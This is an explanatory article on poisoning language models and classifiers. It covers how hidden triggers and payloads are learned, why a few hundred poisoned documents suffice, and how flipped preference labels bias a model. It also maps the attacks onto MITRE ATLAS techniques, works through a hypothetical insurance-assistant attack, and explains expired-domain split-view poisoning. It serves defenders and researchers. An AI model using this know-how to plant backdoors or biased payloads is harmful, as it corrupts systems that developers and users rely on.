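# Data and model poisoning: hidden triggers, manipulated preference labels and the MITRE ATLAS techniques

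## What data poisoning is and how a model learns a trigger

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training data, labels or feedback to change what an AI model learns. Model poisoning means changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for the same purpose. An attacker can do that with poisoned data, with further training or by editing the weights directly. Both are older than large language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 another group attacked spam filters. They put long runs of words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter would learn as spam, and the filter then blocked so much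 legitimate mail that it was of little use.

### Where a language model takes in data

Developers train a language model in several stages, and poisoned data takes a different form in each. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large corpus. Developers scrape much of that corpus from the public web, because few other sources are big enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. Poison at this stage is text on a web page that a crawler collects.

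In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains further on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset and, in principle, carefully made. A poisoned item is a prompt paired with an answer the attacker wants the model to imitate.

Preference training usually comes after that. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these pairs to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. An attacker can poison this data without writing any text, because swapping the label on an existing pair trains the model to prefer the answer originally marked as worse.

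Different organisations often handle collection, training and later adaptation, and SFT and preference data may come from many people by design. A defender therefore needs provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. A shared vocabulary for attacks also helps, and MITRE ATLAS provides one. It is a public catalogue of attack techniques, mitigations and case studies for AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

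### Degradation, bias and backdoors

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. The simplest method is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to training examples, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may take a large percentage of the dataset to do real damage. It is also hard to hide, because the owner can see accuracy and other standard scores fall. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, observed that such attacks tend to work on simpler models, since a network with enough capacity can memorise the bad examples and still do well on clean data.

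Another aim is to bias the model on one topic for everyone who raises it. For example, a model might recommend one company's product whenever a user asks what to buy. Nobody has to type a secret phrase, and overall scores barely change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use "safety alignment drift" for a related change in which a model refuses too few harmful requests, or too many harmless ones, with no explicit trigger. They also found that entirely benign fine-tuning data can cause this drift, so drift alone is weak evidence of an attacker.

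Most of the research literature is about attacks that aim to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and stays hidden otherwise. The trigger is whatever in the input activates the backdoor, and the payload is the output or action that the attacker wants it to produce. A trigger can be a nonsense word, but Li and colleagues also list long text templates, themes, cues that cross from one language to another and continuous vectors fed in below the level of words. They conclude that a trigger is better understood as a kind of condition than as a fixed string. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, add writing style to the list.

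When a trigger can be a topic, the distinction between a biased model and a backdoored one becomes less clear. A workable test is whether ordinary use would meet the trigger condition. Users ask for shopping advice every day, so complaints or a routine audit will reveal a bias there. A condition that almost nobody meets by accident can go unnoticed for as long as the model is in service. Topic triggers also fit poorly with the NIST taxonomy's claim that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the input at test time. The claim holds when the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, but an innocent user can supply a topic trigger by asking about that topic.

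### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

People often confuse poisoning with prompt injection, which also uses text written by an attacker to make a model misbehave. Poisoning changes the model's weights, whereas prompt injection only places instructions in its context, the text the model has available while it produces an answer. Vassilev and colleagues explain that prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so it can treat a sentence in a fetched web page as an instruction.

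Poisoned retrieval documents also leave the model's parameters unchanged. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document store when the user asks a question and pastes the results into the context. An attacker who can edit the store can steer the answers repeatedly, but only when the search returns the planted document. Li and colleagues exclude prompts, in-context examples and retrieved content from their survey of fine-tuning attacks because these don't update any parameters.

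This distinction determines how to clean up after an attack. Deleting a planted document from the retrieval store ends its influence on later answers, but once a model has trained on a poisoned document, deleting that document from the corpus doesn't change the model. The same page can do both kinds of harm if an assistant fetches it today and a crawler copies it into a pre-training corpus next month.

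### How the association forms

Training has no separate step in which a model acquires a backdoor. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the correct next token or label. With n training examples, some clean and some poisoned, that average is

(total loss on clean examples + total loss on poisoned examples) / n

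and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two groups. If the weights can encode "after this string, produce the payload" without spoiling predictions elsewhere, doing so lowers the sum. The way training proceeds may even favour the attacker. Turner and colleagues point out that, for common loss functions, each update gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly. A payload that looks nothing like the normal continuation of a text starts out as just such an example.

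A small count shows why a rare string makes a convenient trigger. It is an illustration and not a model of a neural network. Suppose that a string occurs in 250 poisoned documents, where the payload always follows it, and in k clean documents, where something else always follows. Let p be the predicted chance of the payload after the string. The loss on these documents is

−250 log p − k log(1 − p)

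and it is lowest at p = 250/(250 + k), which is also the answer that plain counting gives. Documents without the string contribute no term containing p. The corpus can hold a million of them or a trillion, and the estimate stays where it is.

| Clean documents with the string (k) | Estimated chance of the payload after it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250/250 = 100% |
| 250 | 250/500 = 50% |
| 25,000 | 250/25,250 ≈ 1% |

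When k is zero, the string always predicts the payload. With 25,000 clean uses, the same 250 documents have little effect, and an attacker who wanted even odds would have to plant 25,000. A rare trigger therefore takes far fewer poisoned documents than a common one. Only the pattern as a whole has to be rare. Two everyday words may each occur millions of times but almost never side by side.

Researchers report two quantities. The poison count is the number of poisoned items or tokens, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. A defender who looked only at the rate could dismiss an effective attack as noise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) backdoored models of several sizes with 250 documents each, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

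Real networks differ from the illustration in two ways. Every training example affects the same weights, so clean text that never contains the trigger string can still weaken what the model learned about it. Networks also generalise beyond exact strings. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey from 2020, describes "no-overlap" attacks on text models, in which the poisoned training sentences contain none of the trigger words but the trained model still produces the attacker's prediction when those words appear. The survey presents this as a way of making poison harder to identify, and searching the corpus for the trigger would find none of the poisoned sentences.

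### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made backdoors a research subject by demonstrating them in image classifiers. It considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result if it reaches an agreed accuracy on the customer's own test images. A dishonest firm would aim to meet that target and also make the network fail on demand.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, the case in the k = 0 row of the table. They added copies of training images with the trigger and a false label, then trained the network as usual. Across 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of true and false digits, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage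 points higher than that of a network trained without the poisoned images. The network failed to give the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

Gu and colleagues trained a sign detector to read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bore a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The detector misread 90% to 94% of stop signs with these triggers as speed limits, depending on the sticker. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. They also trained a related network to give random wrong answers when the yellow square was present. Groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only with the trigger, so the network had learned to detect the sticker as well as recognise signs.

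BadNets assumed an attacker who ran the whole training process. In its digit experiments, the attack still worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and got a working backdoor by poisoning about 75 images, or 0.15% of the set.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

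BadNets uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images carry plainly false labels that inspection can expose. Turner and colleagues tried a crude check on a CIFAR-10 training set containing 100 poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over the whole set and inspected the images with the highest loss. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned images, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Removing only those 20 would leave about 80, and 75 had been enough to create a backdoor. The check is therefore much more useful for detecting poisoning than for removing it.

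A wrong label gives away poisoned text in a similar way. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech", which will make a reviewer who reads it suspicious.

Clean-label poisoning avoids the problem by using only examples whose labels are correct. It also suits attackers who can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but antivirus software decides how to label it. The obvious version adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, and it mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues did this to a quarter of the images in a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

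That failure shows a condition the counting example leaves out, which is that the trigger must reduce the loss beyond what the ordinary features already do. Here the trigger predicts the target label perfectly and no clean example contradicts it, but the network still ignores it because a picture of a bird already contains enough to identify a bird. Once the network has learned the ordinary features, little loss remains for the trigger to remove.

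Turner and colleagues made the trigger useful to the network by altering the poisoned images slightly, so that a person would still accept the label but the images would be hard for a network to classify. With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. They then tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. It was low with the trigger present and stayed high when they removed it, which is very direct evidence that the network was relying on the trigger and had not learned the images themselves.

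Sources differ on how much weaker clean-label attacks are than dirty-label attacks. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in vision-language models, calls clean-label attacks generally less effective but stealthier, and notes that checks for inconsistent labels catch fewer of them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, cites clean-label attacks that often succeed even when a very small share of the training data is poisoned, so defenders can't safely assume these attacks will be weak.

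The terms "dirty label" and "clean label" only partly apply to language models. Pre-training text has no separate label that could be wrong, because the next token is the label, so a document containing a trigger and a payload is unusual but not mislabeled. In SFT, the closest equivalent of a dirty label is an answer that a reviewer would immediately reject, while that of a clean label is an answer that passes review but still teaches the model to associate the trigger with the payload.

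### What a clean test score can show

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Studies count it differently, so ASRs are hard to compare without their counting rules. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, because a correct answer on those would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. With ten equal classes, including them could add up to ten percentage points to the ASR. For a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, Souly and colleagues define ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, they instead report how much the trigger raises perplexity, a score of how improbable the text is to a language model, and treat a rise of more than 50 as success.

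The same experiments use two further measures of how well the backdoor is hidden. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that are normal when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that are normal when the input contains a lookalike of the trigger. Both matter to the attacker because someone will accidentally discover a backdoor that fires on misspellings and other near misses.

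An ordinary benchmark measures only clean accuracy. If two of a test's 10,000 prompts contain the trigger, a backdoor that never fails lowers the score by at most 0.02 percentage points, well within the variation between two training runs on clean data. If no prompt contains the trigger, the test gives no direct evidence about what the model does when one appears. A normal score is therefore decent evidence against general degradation but almost none against a backdoor. The customer in *BadNets* had a private test set and a strict accuracy target, and would still have paid for the poisoned network.

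Clumsy attacks sometimes reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In an extreme run, Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of one class, and the network relied so completely on the trigger that it got the whole class wrong without it. The bomb sticker attack in *BadNets* had a smaller effect. Average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which a buyer might have accepted, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Scores broken down by class would have revealed a problem but not its cause.

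## Describing a poisoning threat with MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS gives each step of an attack on an AI system a name and a number, so that a security team, a data supplier and an auditor can check that they mean the same thing. MITRE (2026) distributes the whole catalogue as one data file. Version 2026.07 includes changes up to 31 July 2026, several of which affect the poisoning entries.

### How the catalogue is organised

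The top level of ATLAS has 16 tactics. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one point in an attack, such as Initial Access (getting into the system), Persistence (keeping a foothold there) or Impact (doing the damage). Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS.

A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. Its number begins with AML.T, though people often drop the "AML", and a three-digit suffix marks a narrower sub-technique. T0018.000, for example, is the first sub-technique of T0018. Each entry has a short description, the dates it was created and last changed, a maturity label and tags for the kinds of system it concerns. The tags are Predictive AI (classifiers and similar models), Generative AI, Agentic AI (models that use tools) and Enterprise (steps that involve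 ordinary IT).

Mitigations are countermeasures and have numbers beginning with M. Case studies record real incidents and researchers' exercises as numbered steps, and each step links one technique to one tactic. MITRE describes the corruption of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users, in four steps. The users reached the bot through its public service (T0047), got their messages into its training data (T0010.002), skewed that data (T0020) and so degraded its replies (T0031). A defender can use the same form to describe an attack that hasn't happened yet.

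ATLAS is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations in the September 2025 version. A count of the July 2026 file gives 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. A threat description that cites ATLAS should name the version, because an entry's name, text or number may have changed since.

### What the maturity labels mean

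The September 2025 version also introduced the maturity label, which MITRE defines as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or another demonstration on a realistic system. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

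The labels do not measure how likely or how difficult an attack is. For example, MITRE rates "Excessive Queries" as only Feasible, although anyone with an account could try to run up a victim's bill by sending a paid AI service too many ordinary requests.

A parent technique can also have a higher label than the sub-technique a defender cares about. T0018, Manipulate AI Model, is labeled Realized, as is its sub-technique for malware hidden in a model file, but its sub-technique for poisoned weights is only Demonstrated. The Realized label on T0018 is therefore not evidence that attackers have poisoned a model's weights.

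Each entry also has a single label that applies to all the kinds of system it covers. T0020, the main entry on poisoned data, is labelled Realized for predictive, generative and agentic AI. The Tay incident is enough to justify that label, but it gives a defender very little evidence about whether anyone has planted a hidden trigger in a current language model.

### The entries on poisoning

These are the entries that someone describing a poisoning threat is most likely to need.

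| Entry | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized |
| T0018.000 Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| T0018.002 Embed Malware | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized |
| T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
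| T0010.002 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access | Realized |
| T0010.003 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Initial Access | Realized |
| T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| T0059 Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact | Demonstrated |
| T0115.000 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| T0115.001 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Resource Development | Realized |

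MITRE has renamed **T0020** from Poison Training Data to Training Data Poisoning, and the current description dates from 31 July 2026. It covers adding, removing or modifying samples, altering labels or annotations, and manipulating feedback or the process that collects data. Because feedback is included, anyone who trains on preferences can use the same entry for a false rating as for a poisoned web page. The possible effects include targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance and backdoors.

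ATLAS lists T0020 only under Persistence, because a poisoned model keeps its bad behaviour after the attacker has gone. A team that looks for T0020 under Initial Access or Impact won't find it. Impact does include T0059, which covers damage to the dataset itself. The attacker makes the data less useful or less trusted, and its owners waste time and money correcting it. This attack can succeed even if no model misbehaves.

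**T0018** covers changes to the model. Its first sub-technique, Poison AI Model (T0018.000), includes editing weights directly, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. It overlaps with T0020 because an attacker who trains a model on poisoned data has done both. One practical way to choose between them is by who runs the training. T0020 fits when the victim trains on data that the attacker has altered, while T0018.000 fits when the attacker trains the model and passes it on.

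The remaining sub-techniques under T0018 need no poisoned training data. An attacker can change the model's architecture, for example by adding a small separate network that detects a trigger and overrides the output. In an exercise that ATLAS records, researchers did this to models inside apps from the Google Play store. An attacker can also hide malicious code in the model file. Files in Pickle, a common format for Python objects, can run commands when a program loads them. The malicious code attacks the computer, and the model may still work normally.

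MITRE added T0018.003, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, on 31 July 2026. A language model receives the user's message inside a template that marks who is speaking and may include standing instructions. Some file formats, such as GGUF, package this template with the weights. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation without changing the weights. To a user this might look like a backdoor, but a defender who compared the weights with a trusted copy would find no difference, and retraining the model wouldn't fix the template. The first check on a suspect download is therefore to read its template, which takes minutes.

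**T0010** describes how the poison arrives. Its data sub-technique covers open datasets and private ones, which an attacker can poison by changing the labels that an outside labelling service produces. Its model sub-technique covers the models that organisations often download and fine-tune on a smaller private dataset. Both sub-techniques describe only the entry point, so a full description also needs T0020 or T0018.

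### Triggers in language models

In T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger, the attacker adds the trigger to an input to activate the backdoor. MITRE tags the technique for predictive AI only and describes the trigger as "perceptual", which fits a sticker on a road sign. The tag is too narrow, because language models have triggers too, as experiments by Souly and colleagues showed. A team that filters ATLAS for generative AI will see the entries for poisoning the data and the model but not the one for activating the backdoor. Until MITRE changes the tag, it is sensible to cite T0043.004 anyway and note the mismatch.

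Several ATLAS entries for generative and agentic systems could be mistaken for descriptions of a backdoor trigger. "Triggered" prompt injection (T0051.002) refers to instructions that take effect when a user acts or an event occurs. "Activation Triggers" (T0084.002) are the emails, documents or keywords that activate an AI agent. Neither involves a response that the model learned to a trigger during training.

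ATLAS also uses "poisoning" for attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged. RAG Poisoning (T0070) plants documents in a retrieval store, AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) alters an agent's memory or conversation, and AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) tampers with the tools an agent calls. MITRE files all three under Persistence, as it does T0020, so a defender can't tell from the tactic whether cleanup means deleting a record or replacing a model.

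### The missing numbers

Older threat descriptions may cite T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets, or T0058, Publish Poisoned Models, neither of which is in the July 2026 file. Their obvious successor is T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which MITRE created on 31 July 2026 with sub-techniques for datasets, models and AI agent tools. A missing number alone is little evidence that a technique was replaced, since the file also skips T0009, T0022 and T0045, among others.

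The technique entries include no note of a merger, so the replacement is an inference, but other entries support it. One describes attackers who buy expired web domains. Large datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list can replace the data there with poisoned data. That entry is listed as last changed on 27 May 2026, yet it links to T0115.000, which didn't exist until two months later. Somebody evidently redirected the link without updating the date, and the link most likely used to point to T0019.

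Someone updating an old document can replace T0019 with T0115.000 and T0058 with T0115.001. Writing the name beside the number is safest, because some of the catalogue's own references are outdated. The data entry under T0010 still uses the old name for T0020, and a link labelled "Steal Web Session Cookie" leads to T0103, which is now Deploy AI Agent. Dates also need caution, since the file gives 27 May 2026 as the catalogue's last modification, although dozens of its entries have July dates.

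### The mitigations and what they ask for

Only two of the 37 mitigation descriptions, M0007 and M0008, mention poisoning. Several other mitigations are also relevant because they control who can change data and models, or record who did.

| Mitigation | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| M0005 Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Put access controls on internal model registries, limit access to production models, and let only approved users reach the training data |
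| M0007 Sanitize Training Data | Detect poisoned data and remove or repair it before training, and repeat this for a model that keeps learning |
| M0008 Validate AI Model | Test for backdoor triggers, data leakage and adversarial influence, and monitor for drift that may indicate tampering |
| M0013 Code Signing | Enforce digital signatures on software, and sign the records that track where models and data came from |
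| M0014 Verify AI Artifacts | Check the cryptographic checksum of every AI artifact |
| M0023 AI Bill of Materials | List all the artifacts and resources that went into building the system |
| M0025 Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Record the source of each dataset and every modification to it |

MITRE's instructions are policy-level. They ask developers to test for backdoor triggers but don't explain how to find an unknown trigger, which is most of the difficulty. The advice on sanitising data is similarly general. It recommends a content policy that removes unwanted material such as explicit or offensive language, which would have helped with Tay but wouldn't catch a polite answer that recommends the wrong product.

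A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. Comparing a file's checksum with the publisher's can reveal that someone has swapped or altered the file since publication. If the publisher poisoned the file before releasing it, the codes will still match. A signature has the same limit, since it can confirm who signed a file but not that the data inside is clean.

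The two records, M0023 and M0025, overlap. They help a firm work out which of its models were trained on a dataset that is later reported as poisoned, but neither stops an attack. Without the records, the firm may have to treat all its models as suspect.

### A worked case

A hypothetical firm runs an assistant for people comparing home insurance. It downloads a model from a public registry and fine-tunes it on 40,000 question-and-answer pairs from a data vendor. The assistant sometimes shows a customer two answers and asks which is better, and every month the firm trains the model on these ratings with DPO. An attacker wants the assistant to recommend one company, Insurer X, whenever a customer asks about flood cover. The trigger is the topic of flood cover, and the payload is the recommendation.

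The firm takes in material from three sources, so it has three sequences to write.

| Step | Bought dataset | Downloaded model | Customers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The attacker publishes altered examples, which the vendor collects (T0115.000) | The attacker trains a model to favour X (T0018.000) and publishes it (T0115.001) | The attacker opens many accounts (T0021) |
| Way in | The firm buys the dataset (T0010.002) | The firm downloads the model (T0010.003) | The attacker uses the assistant as a customer (T0047) |
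| Change to the model | The firm fine-tunes on the poisoned pairs (T0020) | None needed after the download | The firm trains on the false ratings (T0020) |
| Harm | Customers buy unsuitable cover (T0048.003, User Harm) | The same | The same |

Writing out the sequences shows that the rating attack needs neither a break-in nor a dishonest supplier. Restricting access to the training files (M0005) wouldn't stop it, because every customer can legitimately add to them. Checksums wouldn't stop it either, though they are of some use against a tampered model if the firm checks them each time it fetches a file.

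Repeated checks are worthwhile because a model can be harmless when the firm first evaluates it. MITRE describes a "rug pull" (T0109), in which an attacker publishes a good version, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. Masquerading (T0074) covers an attacker who takes over the name of a deleted or renamed account on a model registry, so that programs that still use the old name download the attacker's files. If the firm's software always fetches the latest version, a review done in the first month would miss either method. The firm should add these steps to the model sequence, along with T0018.003 in case the attacker alters the template.

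None of the sequences includes T0043.004, because ordinary customers supply the trigger when they ask about floods, so the attacker never has to. If the attacker had chosen a rare phrase and typed it into the assistant, T0043.004 would come just before the harm. Either way, the attacker can check whether the poisoning worked by asking a question or two (T0042, Verify Attack). MITRE notes that this may be hard to detect because it takes so few queries.

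Two competent people could still write the rating sequence differently. In the Tay case study, MITRE put a supply-chain step (T0010.002) between using the service and poisoning the data. The table above leaves that step out because its description is about datasets and labelling services and fits customers' ratings awkwardly, but including it is just as defensible. An auditor who compares two firms' threat descriptions by technique number alone could mistake this difference in how the threat is recorded for a difference in risk.

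### What the sequence leaves out

Suppose the attacker opens 50 accounts and each can rate 30 answers a day. Over a 30-day month, that makes 45,000 false ratings. If genuine customers supply 60,000, the attacker has supplied 43% of the month's data. If the firm accepts only one rating per account per day, the attacker can supply only 1,500 ratings, or 2.4% of the total. The limit greatly reduces the firm's exposure, but the ATLAS sequence is the same in both cases.

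Even the 2.4% may be misleading. If only 600 of the genuine ratings concern flood cover and all of the attacker's do, the attacker supplies 1,500 of the 2,100 ratings on that topic, or 71%. As with the rare trigger string in the counting illustration, the clean examples that matter most are those that meet the trigger condition. A threat description should therefore give three figures for which ATLAS has no fields: the poison count, the poison rate over the whole dataset and, where the defender can name a plausible trigger, the rate among examples that meet its condition.

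It has no measure of success either. The firm would need to define the payload, such as the assistant naming Insurer X first when asked about flood cover. It would also need a baseline. A clean model might name X first in 12% of such answers because X is a large company, so an attack success rate of 15% would be weak evidence of poisoning, while 60% would be strong evidence. The firm would need to measure the rate over many differently worded questions, because a small sample could easily produce either figure by chance.

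The sequence for the downloaded model also leaves out the firm's later training on its own data, because ATLAS lists the attacker's actions. That training might weaken the attacker's association or leave it intact. Most of all, the firm needs to know whether the backdoor is still there when customers start using the assistant.

An ATLAS description also leaves out likelihood. The maturity labels indicate that someone has used or tested a technique, but the chance that this attacker would target this firm depends on how much Insurer X would gain, what the attack would cost and how easily someone would notice it. Targeting a rarer topic than flood cover would be safer for the attacker but less profitable.

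MITRE asks for some of this elsewhere. In M0035, AI Red Team, added in July 2026, it tells teams to define the attacker's objectives, access, knowledge and resources, rank threats by likelihood and severity, and set success criteria before testing. It also separates task-level metrics, which measure the effect on the AI, from operational metrics, which measure the effect on the system as a whole. In the insurance case, a task-level metric might be the share of flood answers that name X, and an operational metric might be the number of customers who bought X's policy as a result. ATLAS provides the names, but users have to supply the numbers themselves. This is reasonable for a public catalogue, but it means that a completed ATLAS table isn't a risk assessment.

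Ready-made tests may fill part of the gap. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has worked on emulating attacks, with code that lets a team choose which model to test. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots, which a tester can replay without training a model. Emulating a poisoning attack takes at least one training run, plus a clean run for comparison, so it will probably continue to require more compute.

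### How NIST and OWASP divide the same ground

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of learning. It distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model generally, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning. ATLAS groups all the effects of poisoned data under T0020 but gives more detail on how the data reaches the model. ATLAS is more useful to the insurance firm for identifying where bad data could come from, and NIST for deciding what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

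OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers poisoning in a single entry of its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, LLM04 (Data and Model Poisoning). The entry describes the risk for people who build applications and gives example scenarios and preventive measures. Its scope is wider than that of T0020 because it covers embedding data, the numerical representations of text that a retrieval system searches, as well as pre-training and fine-tuning data. ATLAS would usually classify an attack on embedding data as RAG Poisoning.

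A firm that has to report against more than one scheme can keep the ATLAS sequence as its main record and add the other labels. All three insurance sequences fall under LLM04. The closest match in the NIST scheme is backdoor poisoning, although here the customers supply the trigger.

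## Finding out who can alter the training data

All three attacks on the insurance firm began with someone who could change what its model would learn from. Finding those people takes little machine-learning expertise. The firm needs a list of every data source and the answers to four questions about each one:

1. Who can write to it?
2. When does the firm copy it?
3. Who reviews it before training?
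4. Would a change leave a record?

The people who can alter a dataset include everyone upstream. If a vendor buys half its examples from another company, that company's staff belong on the list too. When the data is copied determines how long an attacker has to alter it, and if that time is predictable, the attacker can plan to make changes before it.

A review covers only the data that someone reads. Suppose the firm reads a random 400 of its 40,000 purchased pairs, and 20 of the pairs are poisoned. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned pair is about 18%, and the reader still has to recognise it. A record of changes is also of little use if the person who made a change can edit the record.

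*Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, recommends that security teams focus on write access rather than on the poison itself. This is a good place to start because poison can take almost any form, while most sources, with the major exception of the open web, have a limited number of writers.

### The inventory

These are the usual answers for seven common sources. A firm should replace them with its own and write "unknown" where it doesn't know.

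| Source | Who can write to it | When the developer copies it | Usual review | Record of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone who can publish or post on a site | On the crawler's schedule | Automatic filters | The crawl keeps the text but seldom the author |
| Public dataset | Its keeper and, if it is a list of links, the owner of every linked site | At each download | The keeper's, when compiling the list | Only if someone compares checksums |
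| Hired labellers | The labellers, their managers and whoever writes their instructions | At each delivery | Spot checks or a second labeller | Good, if each label has a worker ID and a date |
| User feedback | Every account holder | At each retraining | Mostly automatic | Server logs |
| Model-generated data | Whoever controls the generating model, its prompts or the pages it reads | When generation runs | Filters, often another model | Only if the developer saves the prompts and model version |
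| Downloaded model | The publisher, and everyone who could write to the publisher's data | At each fetch | Benchmark tests | Good for the file, poor for the data behind it |
| Insiders | Staff and contractors who can change files, filters or training code | Any time before the run | Colleagues, if changes need approval | Version history |

Some of these rows cover more people than they seem to. Whoever writes the labelling instructions, for example, can alter thousands of labels at once, while a dishonest labeller can alter only their own. If the writer tells labellers to prefer answers that name a certain insurer, honest labellers will do so, and a check for careless or dishonest workers will find nothing wrong. The instructions therefore need their own line in the inventory.

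Outsiders can influence model-generated data, even though it looks like an internal source because the firm's own computers produce it. If the generating model came from a public registry, its publisher can influence every example. If the model searches the web while it writes, the owner of any page it reads can influence the examples too.

A firm usually can't see the full inventory that comes with a model it downloads. Where the firm stores its models also matters. Trend Micro, another security company, found 1,453 AI models in software registries with exploitable vulnerabilities.

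The row for insiders also has to include outsiders who obtain an insider's access. MITRE records that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had a misconfigured code repository that let anyone register an account. The repository contained production credentials and keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. An outside security researcher found the mistake in 2020, and MITRE does not mention any tampering with the model.

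In July 2025, someone used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon released the extension with that code four days later. The code was meant to make an AI agent delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The attack didn't change any model weights, but a malicious change to a training file could as easily have gone unnoticed before release.

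### Content that changes after indexing

Most early poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated how an attacker could gain that ability and found two ways.

The first attack affects datasets that contain only web addresses, with a caption or label for the image at each address. Maintainers distribute lists because storing and sharing the images would raise cost, privacy and copyright problems. Everyone who uses the dataset must download the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user can see different content at the same address.

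The attacker only has to buy domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, as in the ATLAS entry on expired domains. Expired domains had hosted 0.71% of the about 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the dataset cost no more than $60 a year, and $1,000 was enough to control at least 0.05%.

Older lists were more exposed. For the same $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces from 2014. COYO-700M was exposed even when it was new. It took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day in August 2022 an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

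In LAION-400M, 0.01% of the data is about 40,000 images. To find out how many an attacker needs, Carlini and colleagues poisoned a private copy of the dataset and trained an image-and-text model on it. The owner of a domain can't change the captions in the list, so the researchers chose images whose captions already suited the attack and replaced only the pictures. They replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target pictures, which is 0.00025% of the data per target. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to 60% of the targets. In a second experiment, they got a safety filter to flag about 90% of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Neither attack used a trigger, because the model learned to misread particular pictures.

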